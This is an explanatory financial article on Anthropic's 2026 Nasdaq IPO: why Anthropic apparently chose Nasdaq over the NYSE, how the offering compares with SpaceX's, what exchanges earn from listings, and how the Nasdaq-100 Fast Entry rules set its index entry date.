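# Anthropic's choice of Nasdaq over the New York Stock Exchange for its 2026 listing

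## The report, the filing and the first day of trading

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It listed them on Nasdaq rather than the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), the other main American stock exchange. Business Insider and Bloomberg had reported the choice in mid-September, citing unnamed sources. The shares began trading on 19 November under the ticker symbol ANT. On 3 December Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the exchange, on 21 December.

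Anthropic's choice of exchange drew more attention than most because of the sums involved. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Nasdaq had already won the listing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, whose offering in June that year set the record for money raised. Anthropic did not explain in its announcements about the sale why it preferred Nasdaq, so any account of its motive is an inference from index rules, timing and what each exchange had to offer.

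### How an IPO works

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. In the United States, the company files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, its accounts and its risks. A company can send the SEC a confidential draft, but it must publish its figures at least 15 days before the roadshow, the round of meetings where managers pitch the shares to investors. During the roadshow, the underwriters, the investment banks that run the sale, collect orders against a published price range. On the final evening, the company and the banks set a single offer price, and the banks divide the shares among the buyers. Trading opens the next day at a price determined by supply and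 demand.

The listing exchange has no part in that evening's sale. It admits the company's shares, applies its listing rules (on the makeup of the board, for instance) and runs the opening and closing auctions, which pool buy and sell orders and set one price for all of them. Between the auctions, other venues compete for the trading. So the exchange's most visible task on the first day is to find the first market price, which Nasdaq and the NYSE do differently.

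The public can usually trade only a small part of a newly listed company, called the free float. It excludes shares held by insiders, strategic investors and others who cannot sell or are unlikely to. Anthropic offered 980 million shares, a little over 5% of the company by value. Existing holders usually sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time, and the float can jump when it ends. When SpaceX's first lock-up expired in August, the number of its shares in public trading more than doubled, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

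Float matters a great deal to index funds. An index fund holds the members of an index in the same proportions as the index and must trade when these change, whether or not its managers think a share is cheap. If a very large company with a small float enters a popular index, the funds must buy from relatively few willing sellers. This is one reason the Nasdaq-100 is part of the argument about Anthropic's choice.

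The last term is the over-allotment option, the underwriters' right to buy extra shares at the offer price for a set period (30 days for Anthropic). The banks typically sell 15% more shares than the base offering contains, so they start out owing shares they do not have. If the price drops below the offer price, they buy those shares in the market, which supports the price. If it rises, buying in the market would lose them money, so they use the option and the company issues the extra shares at the offer price. An IPO can therefore have one total on the night of pricing and a larger one days or weeks later, which causes most of the confusion over whether Anthropic broke SpaceX's record.

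### What Business Insider and Bloomberg reported

Business Insider seems to have reported the story first. 财联社's *Anthropic据悉选择在纳斯达克上市进行IPO* (2026), an item from a Chinese financial newswire, repeated the story and credited Business Insider at 00:16 on 14 September in Beijing (12:16 on Sunday 13 September in New York). One person familiar with the matter had told Business Insider that Anthropic had picked Nasdaq for its potential IPO. A second person said that the listing was planned for October and that Nasdaq had won another important contest between the exchanges.

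About six hours later, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic被曝选定纳斯达克，目标10月上市* (2026) gave a fuller Chinese account. It adds that expectations for Anthropic's valuation ran as high as $2 trillion, a figure not yet final, and that the timing might change because the company had not filed publicly. As background, it notes that a Nasdaq listing is one of the preconditions for joining the Nasdaq-100, that the two exchanges make markets and set the first price differently, and that Nasdaq's systems failed on Facebook's first day of trading in 2012. Nobody in the account, named or unnamed, offers the index rule as Anthropic's motive.

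Indirect but fairly good evidence suggests that Bloomberg followed the same day, New York time. Ведомости's *Anthropic выбрала Nasdaq для проведения потенциально рекордного IPO* (2026), from the Russian business daily, is dated 13 September, which ended in Moscow at 17:00 New York time. It already said the IPO might break the record for money raised, which was Bloomberg's angle and does not appear in other outlets' relays of the Business Insider report. By 19:10 New York time, a financial portal had posted 金融界's *锚定纳斯达克！Anthropic 冲刺创纪录 IPO，募资规模剑指 SpaceX* (2026), a complete Chinese text that matches Bloomberg's story but does not credit Bloomberg. The Indian newspaper Business Standard ran the story in English on the 14th. The Bloomberg report is therefore dated both 13 and 14 September, and each date is correct in some time zones.

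Bloomberg's news came to three points:

- Anthropic had selected Nasdaq, according to one person familiar with the matter.
- It wanted to raise as much as SpaceX had, or more.
- The IPO could come as early as October.

The text also gives some context, including that Nasdaq had hosted the four largest American IPOs of the year so far and that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, over seven times the rate at the end of 2025. It does not give a valuation or the number of shares, or mention the Nasdaq-100 or what the NYSE had offered. Other coverage soon mixed details from the two stories. BriefTea's *AI chatbot maker Anthropic considers Nasdaq for the $2Trillion IPO in October*, a very short summary of the Business Standard version, described a choice already made as still under consideration, and its headline gave the valuation that the Chinese relays credit to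 Business Insider.

Each outlet relied on a single person for the choice of exchange. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was the same person, so the second report was weaker confirmation than it looked. Accounts of the two stories included no reason from Anthropic and no comment from Nasdaq or the NYSE. Once the shares were trading, Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, called the listing "a very proud moment for us", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Widens Nasdaq’s 2026 Lead Over NYSE in U.S. Listings* (2026). She credited Nasdaq's position to its marketing of IPOs, its investor-relations services and its index business, but Anthropic's own explanation is still missing.

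### From an October plan to a November sale

Anthropic's IPO plans were public by September. On 1 June the company announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its Form S-1, which "gives us the option to go public". In August Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was working with Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase and was on track to list before OpenAI (carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, led a presentation to investors. The presentation did not cover valuation, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Standard's *Anthropic expects its IPO size to match SpaceX*.

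The timetable then slipped more than once. Anthropic first planned to publish the prospectus soon after Labor Day, 7 September. According to a later Reuters report, carried by The Express Tribune as *Anthropic delays IPO launch*, publication had moved to late September and the start of marketing to mid-October at the earliest, with the listing to follow days before the midterm elections of 3 November. The prospectus came out on 26 October, so under the 15-day rule the roadshow could not begin before 10 November. Allowing a week for the roadshow, an October listing would in practice have required publication by about 8 October. Anthropic does not seem to have explained the last delay publicly.

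The first on-the-record confirmation came with the filing, six weeks after the leaks. Anthropic (2026) announced that it intended to list its Class A common stock under the symbol ANT on the Nasdaq Global Select Market, the highest of Nasdaq's three listing tiers. It had not yet set the number of shares or the price range. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also gives no fixed date for the sale, only "as soon as practicable" after the registration took effect.

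When the roadshow opened in November, Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78, according to Telecompaper's *Anthropic prices 980 million IPO shares at USD 83* (2026). At the top of that range, the sale would have raised $64.35 billion. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, and the company set the price at $83 that evening. Compton's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range* (2026) initially cited a single source for the price. Anthropic (2026) confirmed it and gave the size as 980 million shares. The company and its holders sold 19% more shares than they had first planned, at a price 6% above the top of the range.

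Anthropic issued 956,351,354 of those shares, and existing holders sold the other 23,648,646, only about 2.4% of the total. SpaceX's IPO included no shares from existing holders. Anthropic's sale grossed $81.34 billion. According to the prospectus, as quoted by EconoTimes, Anthropic would receive $78.84 billion and the selling holders $1.95 billion before expenses, which implies that the underwriters kept about $0.55 billion, or 0.7% of the sale.

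Alongside the IPO, Anthropic sold $26 billion of a separate class of stock, Class N, in a private placement to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC. The two sales raised roughly $105 billion for the company. Shares held by strategic investors like these would not normally count towards the free float.

### The first day

Nasdaq's opening auction on 19 November set a first price of $111.50, 34% above the offer price. Investors who had received shares the night before had a combined paper gain of $27.9 billion. Part of that gain may be a loss to Anthropic, but the opening price only had to clear the orders in one auction, and the banks might not have been able to place all 980 million shares at $111.50.

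Reuters counted more than 800 million shares traded during the session. The volume shows how quickly ownership can turn over in a company whose float is a small part of its stock. It does not mean that four in five of the original buyers sold their shares, because the same share can trade many times in a day.

In September, bankers told potential investors that the offering might value Anthropic at about $2 trillion, according to a New York Times report in Wealth Professional's *Anthropic chases a record US$2 trillion debut on Wall Street*. The offer price valued the company well below that, but the first trading price of $111.50 valued it at about $2 trillion, more than double the $965 billion valuation at which it had raised money in May.

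### Whether the offering was a record

From the first evening, reports conflicted on whether Anthropic's share sale was larger than SpaceX's. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) described it as larger, while an EconoTimes headline put it below SpaceX's completed deal. Both are correct because they refer to different totals.

SpaceX raised $75.0 billion in its base offering. Its underwriters then used their option to buy more shares, bringing the total to $86.25 billion. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* takes both amounts from SpaceX's prospectus. Some outlets round the total to $86.2 billion and others to $86.3 billion. The New York Times reported $85.7 billion, a difference too small to change the ranking. Anthropic's option covers 147 million shares, exactly 15% of the base offering, and would add $12.2 billion at $83 a share.

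| | SpaceX, June 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base offering | $75.0 billion | $81.34 billion |
| Over-allotment option in full | $11.25 billion | $12.20 billion |
| Total with the option | $86.25 billion | $93.54 billion, if the banks use all of it |
| Company's value at the offer price | $1.765 trillion | about $1.5 trillion |

Anthropic's IPO was the largest ever by base offering. On the night of pricing, it was $4.9 billion smaller than SpaceX's final total. To close that gap, the underwriters would need to buy about 59 million extra shares, 40% of their option.

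The banks have a strong reason to use the option. The Standard notes that banks typically do so when a share rises in early trading, and at the opening price each share they owed would have cost them $28.50 more in the market than through the option. Unless Anthropic's shares fall back towards $83, the banks will probably take most or all of the 147 million shares. They have 30 days, until about 18 December, and by early December they do not seem to have announced a decision. Until they do, it is safest to say that Anthropic's was the largest base offering on record and will probably be the largest in total. Whatever the banks decide, SpaceX keeps the higher valuation at the offer price.

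## How Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange competed for the largest listings of 2026

SpaceX and Anthropic both listed on Nasdaq, whose standard entry fee for companies their size was $325,000. The banks that sold Anthropic's shares kept about $550 million. Exchanges still compete hard for such listings because most of the benefit comes later, through other parts of their business.

### What an exchange earns from a listing

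American exchanges charge companies a one-time entry fee and an annual fee. For 2026, Nasdaq raised the entry fee on its two upper tiers from $295,000 to $325,000. The annual fee depends on how many shares the company has outstanding. In January 2024, it ranged from $52,500 to $182,500 for most companies, according to *Quick Summary* (2024), a listing guide by the law firm Baker McKenzie. Nasdaq has since revised the scale, but even if the maximum had doubled, Anthropic's entry fee and first full annual fee would total less than $700,000.

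The NYSE's fees are roughly the same size as Nasdaq's, and companies have little room to negotiate. Nasdaq said in its notice of the 2026 changes that it would apply the new fees in the same way to all issuers, so it could not openly offer a trillion-dollar company a discount to win its listing.

Entry fees are a small share of revenue for both exchanges' owners. Nasdaq spreads each entry fee over several years in its accounts, according to its 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*). Fees from earlier years added $34 million to its revenue in 2025, and that year's new listings probably added a few million more. Together they made up less than 1% of its net revenue of $5.25 billion. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the NYSE, earns roughly half a billion dollars a year from listings, about a twentieth of its net revenue. Most of that must come from annual fees paid by companies that went public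 long ago.

Nasdaq does not publish a separate figure for annual fees. It reports listings together with market data sales, as the first line of this table shows.

| Nasdaq's net revenue, $ million | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and listing services | 678 | 749 | 804 |
| Index | 459 | 528 | 827 |
| Workflow and insights (includes services to companies) | 410 | 467 | 506 |
| Market services (trading) | 1,005 | 987 | 1,201 |
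| Financial technology | 772 | 1,099 | 1,850 |
| Total, with other revenue | 3,420 | 3,895 | 5,249 |

The number of IPOs on Nasdaq rose from 130 in 2023 to 281 in 2025, but revenue from data and listings rose only 7%, and part of that increase came from data sales and prices. A good year for IPOs adds very little to this revenue, at least at first.

Trading is worth more to Nasdaq than listing fees. Its exchanges matched only 14.2% of American share volume in 2025, down from 16.5% in 2023, but a listing secures the stock's opening and closing auctions, and index funds do much of their buying at the close. Nasdaq does not report auction revenue, but it earned $515 million net from all share trading, including in Europe. Its American exchanges matched 625.7 billion shares, so it earned at most 82 cents per thousand shares matched there. At that rate, the 800 million Anthropic shares that changed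 hands on the first day would have brought in about $660,000 if Nasdaq had matched them all. It matched only some of them, and auction orders may bring in more or less than the average. Even so, trading in a stock this active could plausibly bring in as much as the entry fee within weeks or months, and the revenue continues afterwards.

A listing can increase an exchange's income from market data. Nasdaq sells a detailed feed of its order book, including the imbalances between buy and sell orders, and traders have more reason to pay for it when the shares they watch open and close on Nasdaq. The American exchanges also share the income from a common feed of quotes and trades, and Nasdaq received $139 million of it in 2025. Each exchange's share depends on its trading and quoting, so a listing increases that share only if it draws activity to the exchange.

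Services to companies are a less obvious gain for an exchange. Nasdaq sells investor-relations advice, shareholder analysis and software for board meetings, including to companies listed elsewhere. It gives some newly listed companies a free package of these services, which it accounts for over three years. The package is part of Nasdaq's bid for the listing, and the services become a source of income only if the company keeps them and starts paying.

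A listing like Anthropic's could matter most to Nasdaq's index business. Fund managers pay Nasdaq a licence fee, set as a percentage of the assets in funds that follow its indexes. At the end of 2025, exchange-traded products that follow these indexes held $882 billion, of which $640 billion followed the Nasdaq-100 and closely related indexes. Nasdaq earned 80% more from indexes in 2025 than in 2021, and in 2025 it earned more from indexes than from data and listings for the first time in that period.

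Adding Anthropic to the index does not by itself increase those fees, because the funds sell some of their other holdings to buy its shares and their total assets stay the same. Nasdaq gains if savers put more money into the funds because the index contains the companies they want to own, or if they would have taken money out of an index that lacked them. Nasdaq's total index revenue in 2025 was about $1.1 million for every $1 billion in the tracking products. That rate is generous because it includes fees on futures and data. At that rate, an extra $300 million in the funds, less than 0.05% of the money already following the Nasdaq-100, would bring Nasdaq as much each year as Anthropic's one-time entry fee. The index could therefore easily bring in more than the entry fee, though nobody can yet show how much money one listing attracts.

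The prestige of a large listing probably helps an exchange pitch to the next company, which may like to list alongside its competitors and customers, though prestige does not appear as an item in the exchange's accounts.

### The widest gap since 1995

After Anthropic's debut, Reuters published a comparison of the two exchanges from Dealogic, which tracks securities offerings. According to EconoTimes, which relayed the figures, Nasdaq had hosted 64 American IPOs in 2026 that raised about $201.8 billion, while the NYSE had hosted 42 that raised $20.8 billion. The $181 billion difference was the widest since Dealogic's series began in 1995. Nasdaq hosted about 60% of the two exchanges' IPOs, and those offerings raised about 91% of the money.

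As recently as 2017, the NYSE was well ahead in money raised, with $28.8 billion from 69 IPOs against Nasdaq's $9.3 billion from 86. Nasdaq already had more IPOs then, but they raised an average of $108 million each, against $417 million on the NYSE. Since then, large IPOs have shifted toward Nasdaq.

By Dealogic's count, Nasdaq led in six of the eight years from 2018 to 2025. Nasdaq says 2025 was its seventh consecutive year as the top American exchange by proceeds, so the two counts must differ on at least one year. Nasdaq compiles its own figures and warns that they may not match other IPO data. Its 2025 total, for example, includes 155 IPOs of operating companies that raised a little over $24 billion, or about $155 million each on average, so many of those listings must have been very small.

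### How much of the lead comes from three companies

The $181 billion gap could mean that companies in general now prefer Nasdaq, or that a few very large ones did. Excluding Anthropic, SpaceX and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory-chip maker, from Nasdaq's total would test which explanation fits better.

The result depends on whether Dealogic included the over-allotment option in SpaceX's total and whether it counted SK Hynix. Reuters' figures don't show which choices it made. SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion in the United States in July, but its shares had traded in Seoul for decades. This was not strictly a first sale to the public, so data providers can reasonably differ on whether to call it an IPO.

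| SpaceX counted at | SK Hynix counted as an IPO? | Left on Nasdaq without the three | Compared with the NYSE's $20.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $86.25 billion | Yes | $7.7 billion | 0.4 times |
| $75.0 billion | Yes | $19.0 billion | 0.9 times |
| $86.25 billion | No | $34.2 billion | 1.6 times |
| $75.0 billion | No | $45.5 billion | 2.2 times |

So the NYSE comes out ahead if Dealogic counts SK Hynix and behind if it does not.

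Another total from the same year suggests that Dealogic's count leaves out SK Hynix. American IPOs had raised $160.6 billion by mid-September, according to 金融界, which counts SK Hynix as an IPO and puts SpaceX at $86.3 billion. Adding Anthropic's $81.3 billion gives $241.9 billion. Dealogic's total for the two exchanges was only $222.6 billion in November, two months later, so its count must be narrower by at least $19.3 billion. Counting only SpaceX's base offering would remove $11.25 billion, which is too little to explain the gap, but leaving out SK Hynix would remove $26.5 billion, which is enough.

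This is an inference from two databases with different rules. The numbers could also fit if Dealogic counts SK Hynix but leaves out every company's over-allotment option. But other IPOs would then have had to raise almost nothing between mid-September and mid-November, which seems unlikely.

The September total also directly supports the lower half of the table. Excluding SpaceX and SK Hynix, it comes to $47.8 billion. The NYSE's total was only about $20.8 billion two months later, so at least $27 billion of the September figure was on Nasdaq.

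Without its three giants, Nasdaq would probably still have had a solid lead, raising roughly 1.6 to 2.2 times as much as the NYSE instead of almost ten times. The remainder includes the other two of the year's four largest IPOs to mid-September, and excluding them would narrow the lead further. NYSE IPOs raised about $495 million each on average, while Nasdaq's other 62 averaged between $550 million and $735 million. The two exchanges were competing on fairly even terms for companies below the very top.

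### SpaceX, SK Hynix and the NYSE's wins

SpaceX was the first of the three to list. It set its price at $135 a share on the evening of 11 June and began trading the next day under the symbol SPCX, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX is being fast-tracked into major stock indexes* (2026). ABC News' *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx* (2026) reported that it joined the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July. It did so after exactly 15 trading days, under a Nasdaq rule that took effect on 1 May. This timing makes quick entry to the index a plausible reason for SpaceX's choice, and it gave Anthropic a working example two months before its own choice became public. But neither exchange seems to have published its offer to SpaceX, so outsiders can do little more than compare the outcome with what Nasdaq had to offer.

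SK Hynix followed within weeks. Unlike SpaceX and Anthropic, it already had a home exchange, public accounts and a market price, and needed only an additional venue in America. Nasdaq's success with a foreign manufacturer weakens the argument that the exchange simply benefited from loyalty among Californian technology companies. It fits quite well with another explanation, that chip and AI companies like to trade alongside one another. Nvidia, a major customer for SK Hynix's memory, is on Nasdaq.

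The four largest American IPOs to mid-September were all on Nasdaq, and Anthropic's then brought the count to five. 金融界 names only two of the four, SpaceX and SK Hynix. The other two and every other company that had gone public by then raised the remaining $47.8 billion between them, so both were much smaller than SpaceX's.

None of the NYSE's 42 IPOs in 2026 was of that size, and together they raised $20.8 billion, less than SK Hynix's sale alone. In 2025, however, the NYSE had won three of the year's most closely watched technology IPOs, those of Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, the design-software company Figma and the payments company Klarna. It seems more likely that a few companies of unprecedented size had different needs, or that Nasdaq had something new to offer them, than that the whole industry changed its mind about the NYSE within a year.

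### Companies that changed exchange

Exchanges also compete for companies that are already public. Switching exchanges raises no money and needs no underwriters, so it is clearer evidence of how much a company values an exchange.

In 2025, 20 operating companies moved to Nasdaq from the NYSE or its smaller sister market, NYSE American, according to Nasdaq. Including funds that switched their listings, more than $1.24 trillion of market value moved to Nasdaq, the first annual total above $1 trillion. Walmart's transfer in December, the largest on record, accounted for well over half of the total.

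As with IPOs, the total is very large, but most of it comes from one company's decision. Only 20 companies switched, to an exchange that lists more than 3,000. Still, Walmart's move after more than half a century on the NYSE is evidence that Nasdaq also appeals to companies outside technology.

Companies also move from Nasdaq to the NYSE, as the British drugmaker AstraZeneca did in February 2026. Nasdaq's report includes a total for companies that joined the exchange but not for those that left, so its $1.24 trillion is a gross figure. The net movement in 2025 was probably still large and in Nasdaq's favour, because few departures could be big enough to offset Walmart's arrival.

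### Nasdaq's explanation and the pressure on the NYSE

Friedman, Nasdaq's chief executive, credited its IPO marketing, investor relations and indexes. By investor relations, she meant putting companies in touch with the large asset managers that might buy and hold their shares. She also pointed to long contact with Anthropic; Nasdaq is an Anthropic customer. Owen Lau, an analyst at the brokerage Clear Street, broadly agreed. He told Reuters that Nasdaq's long-established index and private-markets businesses gave the NYSE "a very hard problem" to solve, EconoTimes reported.

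Friedman has an interest in crediting Nasdaq's own services, and her account is hard to reconcile with the timing. Nasdaq has had an index business since 1985, yet in 2017 IPOs on the NYSE raised three times as much as those on Nasdaq. The existence of that business therefore cannot explain why Nasdaq later overtook the NYSE. An explanation has to identify which of Nasdaq's advantages grew.

Exchange-traded products that follow Nasdaq's indexes grew from $315 billion in assets at the start of 2023 to $882 billion three years later. Joining those indexes therefore brought a company far more automatic buyers, and after May 2026 a very large company could join within weeks. Marketing and investor relations may also help explain why companies chose Nasdaq, but its published figures show no comparable change in either. Its marketing and advertising costs rose from $54 million to $65 million in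 2025, an increase too small to be strong evidence for or against the marketing explanation.

The mix of companies also changed. The businesses that needed the most capital in 2026 built AI models, chips and rockets, and Nasdaq already listed most of the largest American technology companies. With the same services, Nasdaq might have won much less business if the year's largest listings had been banks or oil producers. Its three big wins were also related, which makes them weaker evidence of a general preference for Nasdaq than three independent decisions would be. SK Hynix and Anthropic both chose Nasdaq after seeing SpaceX do so, and each listing made the exchange look more like the usual place for such companies.

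It is hard to judge how much Anthropic's commercial tie with Nasdaq affected its choice of exchange. The tie may have given Nasdaq's managers easier access to Anthropic's, but Anthropic sells to many companies, and Nasdaq's purchases make up a tiny share of its revenue.

NYSE executives were under growing pressure to win the next very large IPO, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *Anthropic Listing Extends Nasdaq's Dominant Run Against Arch-rival NYSE* (2026). The NYSE did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. The pressure is unlikely to be about fees, because $325,000 is negligible for Intercontinental Exchange and even the loss of several large listings would take years to show in its listings revenue. Lost auctions and data sales would matter more, and so might the impression among future candidates that the largest companies now list elsewhere.

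### The listings still to be won

Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, said in November that some smaller companies were moving their offerings to early 2027 to give investors time to absorb Anthropic's, EconoTimes reported. He thought the deals remained viable. The NYSE has been competing on fairly even terms for companies of this sort, so a busy start to 2027 could improve its listing figures without any change in what it offers.

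A listing by OpenAI would affect the competition between the two exchanges most. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview in September that the company would not go public in 2026, for safety reasons. On 12 September, the day before the first report of Anthropic's choice, Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for AI development to slow down because of its growing risks, according to 金融界. OpenAI's postponement left Anthropic without a direct rival for investors' money in the autumn and gave the NYSE more time to respond to Nasdaq's index.

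Nasdaq would start that contest with two very similar listings. In a newsletter piece in *AI* that criticizes how quickly index funds must buy such shares, Parekh (2026) describes SpaceX as the template and Anthropic as the follower, and guesses that OpenAI will be next, perhaps in 2027. In his statement, Altman ruled out 2026 but left the later date and the exchange open.

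## The view that the Nasdaq-100 index drew Anthropic to Nasdaq

Only Nasdaq could offer Anthropic a place in the Nasdaq-100. A company must have its primary American listing on Nasdaq to join the index, and a member that moves to the NYSE loses its place. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track the index, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). In May 2026, six weeks before SpaceX's debut and six months before Anthropic's, Nasdaq cut the time the largest new listings must wait to join the index from at least three months to 15 trading days.

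Owen Lau of Clear Street told Reuters that the indexes were probably the major reason for Nasdaq's dominance. He was speaking of the exchange's record in general and does not seem to have claimed inside knowledge of Anthropic's decision. But his explanation fits Anthropic better than it fits most companies, because very few are large enough to qualify for the shorter wait to join the Nasdaq-100.

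### What early entry offers a company

An index fund usually keeps a company's shares for as long as the company stays in the index. That makes it a convenient shareholder for a company that has just sold a stake of about 5% and has much more stock yet to reach the market.

Most of that stock is under lock-up. The waiting periods at major indexes were sometimes longer than the lock-up, according to *IPO & (Almost) Immediate Index Inclusion* (2026), a post on a website for corporate lawyers. A company could therefore face heavy selling before any index fund had to buy. If the company enters an index after a few weeks, the funds already own some of its stock when the first lock-up expires, and they buy more as the float grows.

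Anthropic receives none of the money that index funds spend on its shares, because they buy from other shareholders. It gains only if investors in the IPO paid more because they expected the funds to buy later. Those investors at least knew the timetable. Two days before the debut, Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) gave 21 December as the entry date if the shares began trading that Thursday as planned.

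Existing holders have a more direct interest. They kept nearly all of their stock in the offering, so they benefit from a higher or steadier price over the following months. They presumably include the founders, managers and large investors who had the most influence over where to list.

The pattern of listings in 2026 fits this account fairly well. The shorter wait is open only to companies worth more than about $100 billion. SpaceX and Anthropic, both worth far more than that, chose Nasdaq, while the two exchanges competed on fairly even terms for smaller companies. The NYSE's best-known technology listings of 2025 also fit. Figma listed before the shorter wait existed and would have been much too small for it. Circle and Klarna may not have been eligible for the Nasdaq-100 at all, because they are in or close to finance and the index excludes companies that its classification system treats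 as financial.

### How the rules worked before May 2026

Until 1 May 2026, a company could join the Nasdaq-100 only if Nasdaq chose it at the annual reconstitution (the December review of the whole membership), if it replaced a member that had dropped out during the year, or if an existing member spun it off.

A newcomer also had to trade for three full calendar months, not counting the month of its debut. Trading on the NYSE counted toward this seasoning period, so a company that switched exchanges did not have to start again. To complete it in time for the December review, a newcomer had to list by the last trading day of August. One that listed in September might have to wait 15 months, until the following year's review, unless a place opened sooner.

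The last obstacle was the free-float requirement. According to its log of changes to the index rules (Nasdaq, 2026), Nasdaq had no minimum until June 2024, when it began to require that at least 10% of a security's shares be in free float.

These rules suited an index whose new members had usually been public for years, but they worked badly for a company that was already larger than most of the index's members when it listed. Reuters' *Nasdaq proposes "fast entry" rule to speed up inclusion* (February 2026) reported that delays had kept major IPOs and companies transferring from other exchanges out of the index for months.

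### From proposal to rule

Nasdaq consulted on new rules from 2 to 27 February 2026. A Reuters report on 4 February linked the plan to the expected IPOs of SpaceX and Anthropic, and a briefing by the law firm Ashurst also mentions OpenAI. Anthropic sent the SEC its confidential draft four months later, so it had plenty of time to take the new rules into account.

On 30 March, Nasdaq (2026) announced that it had approved all six proposals in its consultation paper (Nasdaq, 2026), two of them with modifications. The changes took effect on 1 May. Several dealt with routine matters, such as when to remove members that had become too small. A company about to list had reason to care about the ranking of unlisted shares, the quick route called Fast Entry and the end of the 10% minimum float.

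Nasdaq used to rank companies by the value of their listed shares alone. Founders and early investors often hold separate classes of stock that never trade, so a very large company could rank far lower than its total value warranted. Nasdaq now counts every class in the ranking and values unlisted shares at the market price of the listed ones. It still excludes unlisted shares when it sets a company's weight in the index.

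Anthropic has more than one class of stock, but it hardly needed this change. At the opening price of $111.50, the 980 million shares in its IPO were worth $109 billion, enough alone to exceed the roughly $100 billion that Nasdaq gave as the cutoff for Fast Entry at the end of 2025.

The end of the 10% minimum float mattered much more. Anthropic sold a little over 5% of the company, or about 6% if the banks use their whole over-allotment option. Nasdaq measured float against listed shares only, so the percentage under the old rule would have been somewhat higher, but it would have reached 10% only if unlisted classes made up roughly 40% or more of the company. SpaceX sold less than 5%, even with the over-allotment option. Under the old rule, both companies would probably have had to wait for lock-ups to expire to qualify for the index. Nasdaq now admits companies with a small float and limits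 their weight instead.

Nasdaq's examples suggest that it had very large companies with few publicly traded shares in mind. The consultation paper describes a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion with only 5% of its listed shares in free float, which the rules at the time would have excluded. In a Q&A updated in July, Nasdaq (2026) used another hypothetical company, newly public at $1 trillion with 6% of its shares sold. Very few real companies have resembled either example, and two of those listed on Nasdaq within the year.

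### Who supported Fast Entry

Nasdaq (2026) wrote in its summary of the responses that asset managers and index fund managers mostly supported Fast Entry. Some respondents asked for a wait longer than 15 days, and others for a shorter one. The opposition came from several individual investors, who worried mainly about what index funds would pay for unproven shares. Nasdaq said their submissions were worded almost identically. A few other respondents asked whether and how the rule would apply to the indexes that Nasdaq builds from the Nasdaq-100.

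Nasdaq wrote this summary about its own proposal and gave no numbers, so it is weak evidence of how opinion was divided. Identical wording suggests an organized campaign, but that is irrelevant to whether the investors were right. Support from index-fund managers also needs careful reading, because their employers judge them on how closely a fund follows its index, and a fund can do that well even when its savers overpay for a share.

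Nasdaq had promised not to identify respondents, so the summary does not name them, and outsiders cannot tell whether SpaceX, Anthropic or any of their banks commented.

Nasdaq changed the proposal in two ways that affect Fast Entry. The original version exempted newcomers from the index's minimum trading requirement, but the final rules keep it, measured from the first day of trading instead of over three months. The final rules also let Nasdaq postpone an entry that would interfere with a scheduled review, and this change set the date of Anthropic's entry.

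### Anthropic's route into the index

Under the methodology in force since 1 May, Nasdaq (2026) handles a newly public company in three steps:

1. At the close of the seventh trading day, Nasdaq ranks the company by full market capitalization, which is the value of all its shares, listed and unlisted. The company qualifies if it would stand among the 40 largest current members. It must also meet the index's other conditions, apart from seasoning.
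2. After the close of the tenth trading day, Nasdaq announces the addition, which gives index funds at least five trading days to prepare.
3. After the close of the fifteenth trading day, the company joins the index, and its membership counts from the next morning's opening.

The index can temporarily have more than 100 members because a newly added company does not replace an existing one. The annual reconstitution brings the number back down.

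The timetable changes when the fifteenth trading day falls in a month with a scheduled review (March, June, September or December). If the company has completed its seventh trading day by the review's reference date, which is the last trading day of the previous month, it joins the index with the review. Otherwise, it has to wait until at least five trading days after the review takes effect. The exception exists because index funds might otherwise have to adjust all their holdings twice within a few days.

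Anthropic passed the tests by a wide margin. Its value at the offer price was roughly 15 times the cutoff Nasdaq had given. The trading requirement is an average of $5 million a day, or about 45,000 shares at the opening price, and more than 800 million Anthropic shares traded on the first day.

Its calendar was much tighter. Trading began on Thursday 19 November, and the market closed for Thanksgiving a week later, so the seventh trading day was Monday 30 November. That was also the last trading day of the month and therefore the reference date for the December review. The tenth trading day was Thursday 3 December, and Nasdaq made its announcement that evening. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) noted that other changes to the index would take effect on the same date as Anthropic's entry. Nasdaq should name them on 11 December, according to its published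 calendar.

Anthropic's fifteenth trading day is 10 December. Under the rule Nasdaq first proposed, Anthropic would have joined the index on the morning of 11 December. Because December has a scheduled review, entry moved to Monday 21 December, when the review takes effect. By then Anthropic's shares will have traded for 21 trading days, six more than SpaceX's had when it joined in July.

Small differences in the date of the debut could have moved the entry date by weeks or not at all, as the rules and the stock market's holidays imply:

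| First day of trading | Seventh trading day | Fifteenth trading day | Entry into the Nasdaq-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | 17 November | 30 November | 1 December |
| 10 November | 18 November | 1 December | 21 December |
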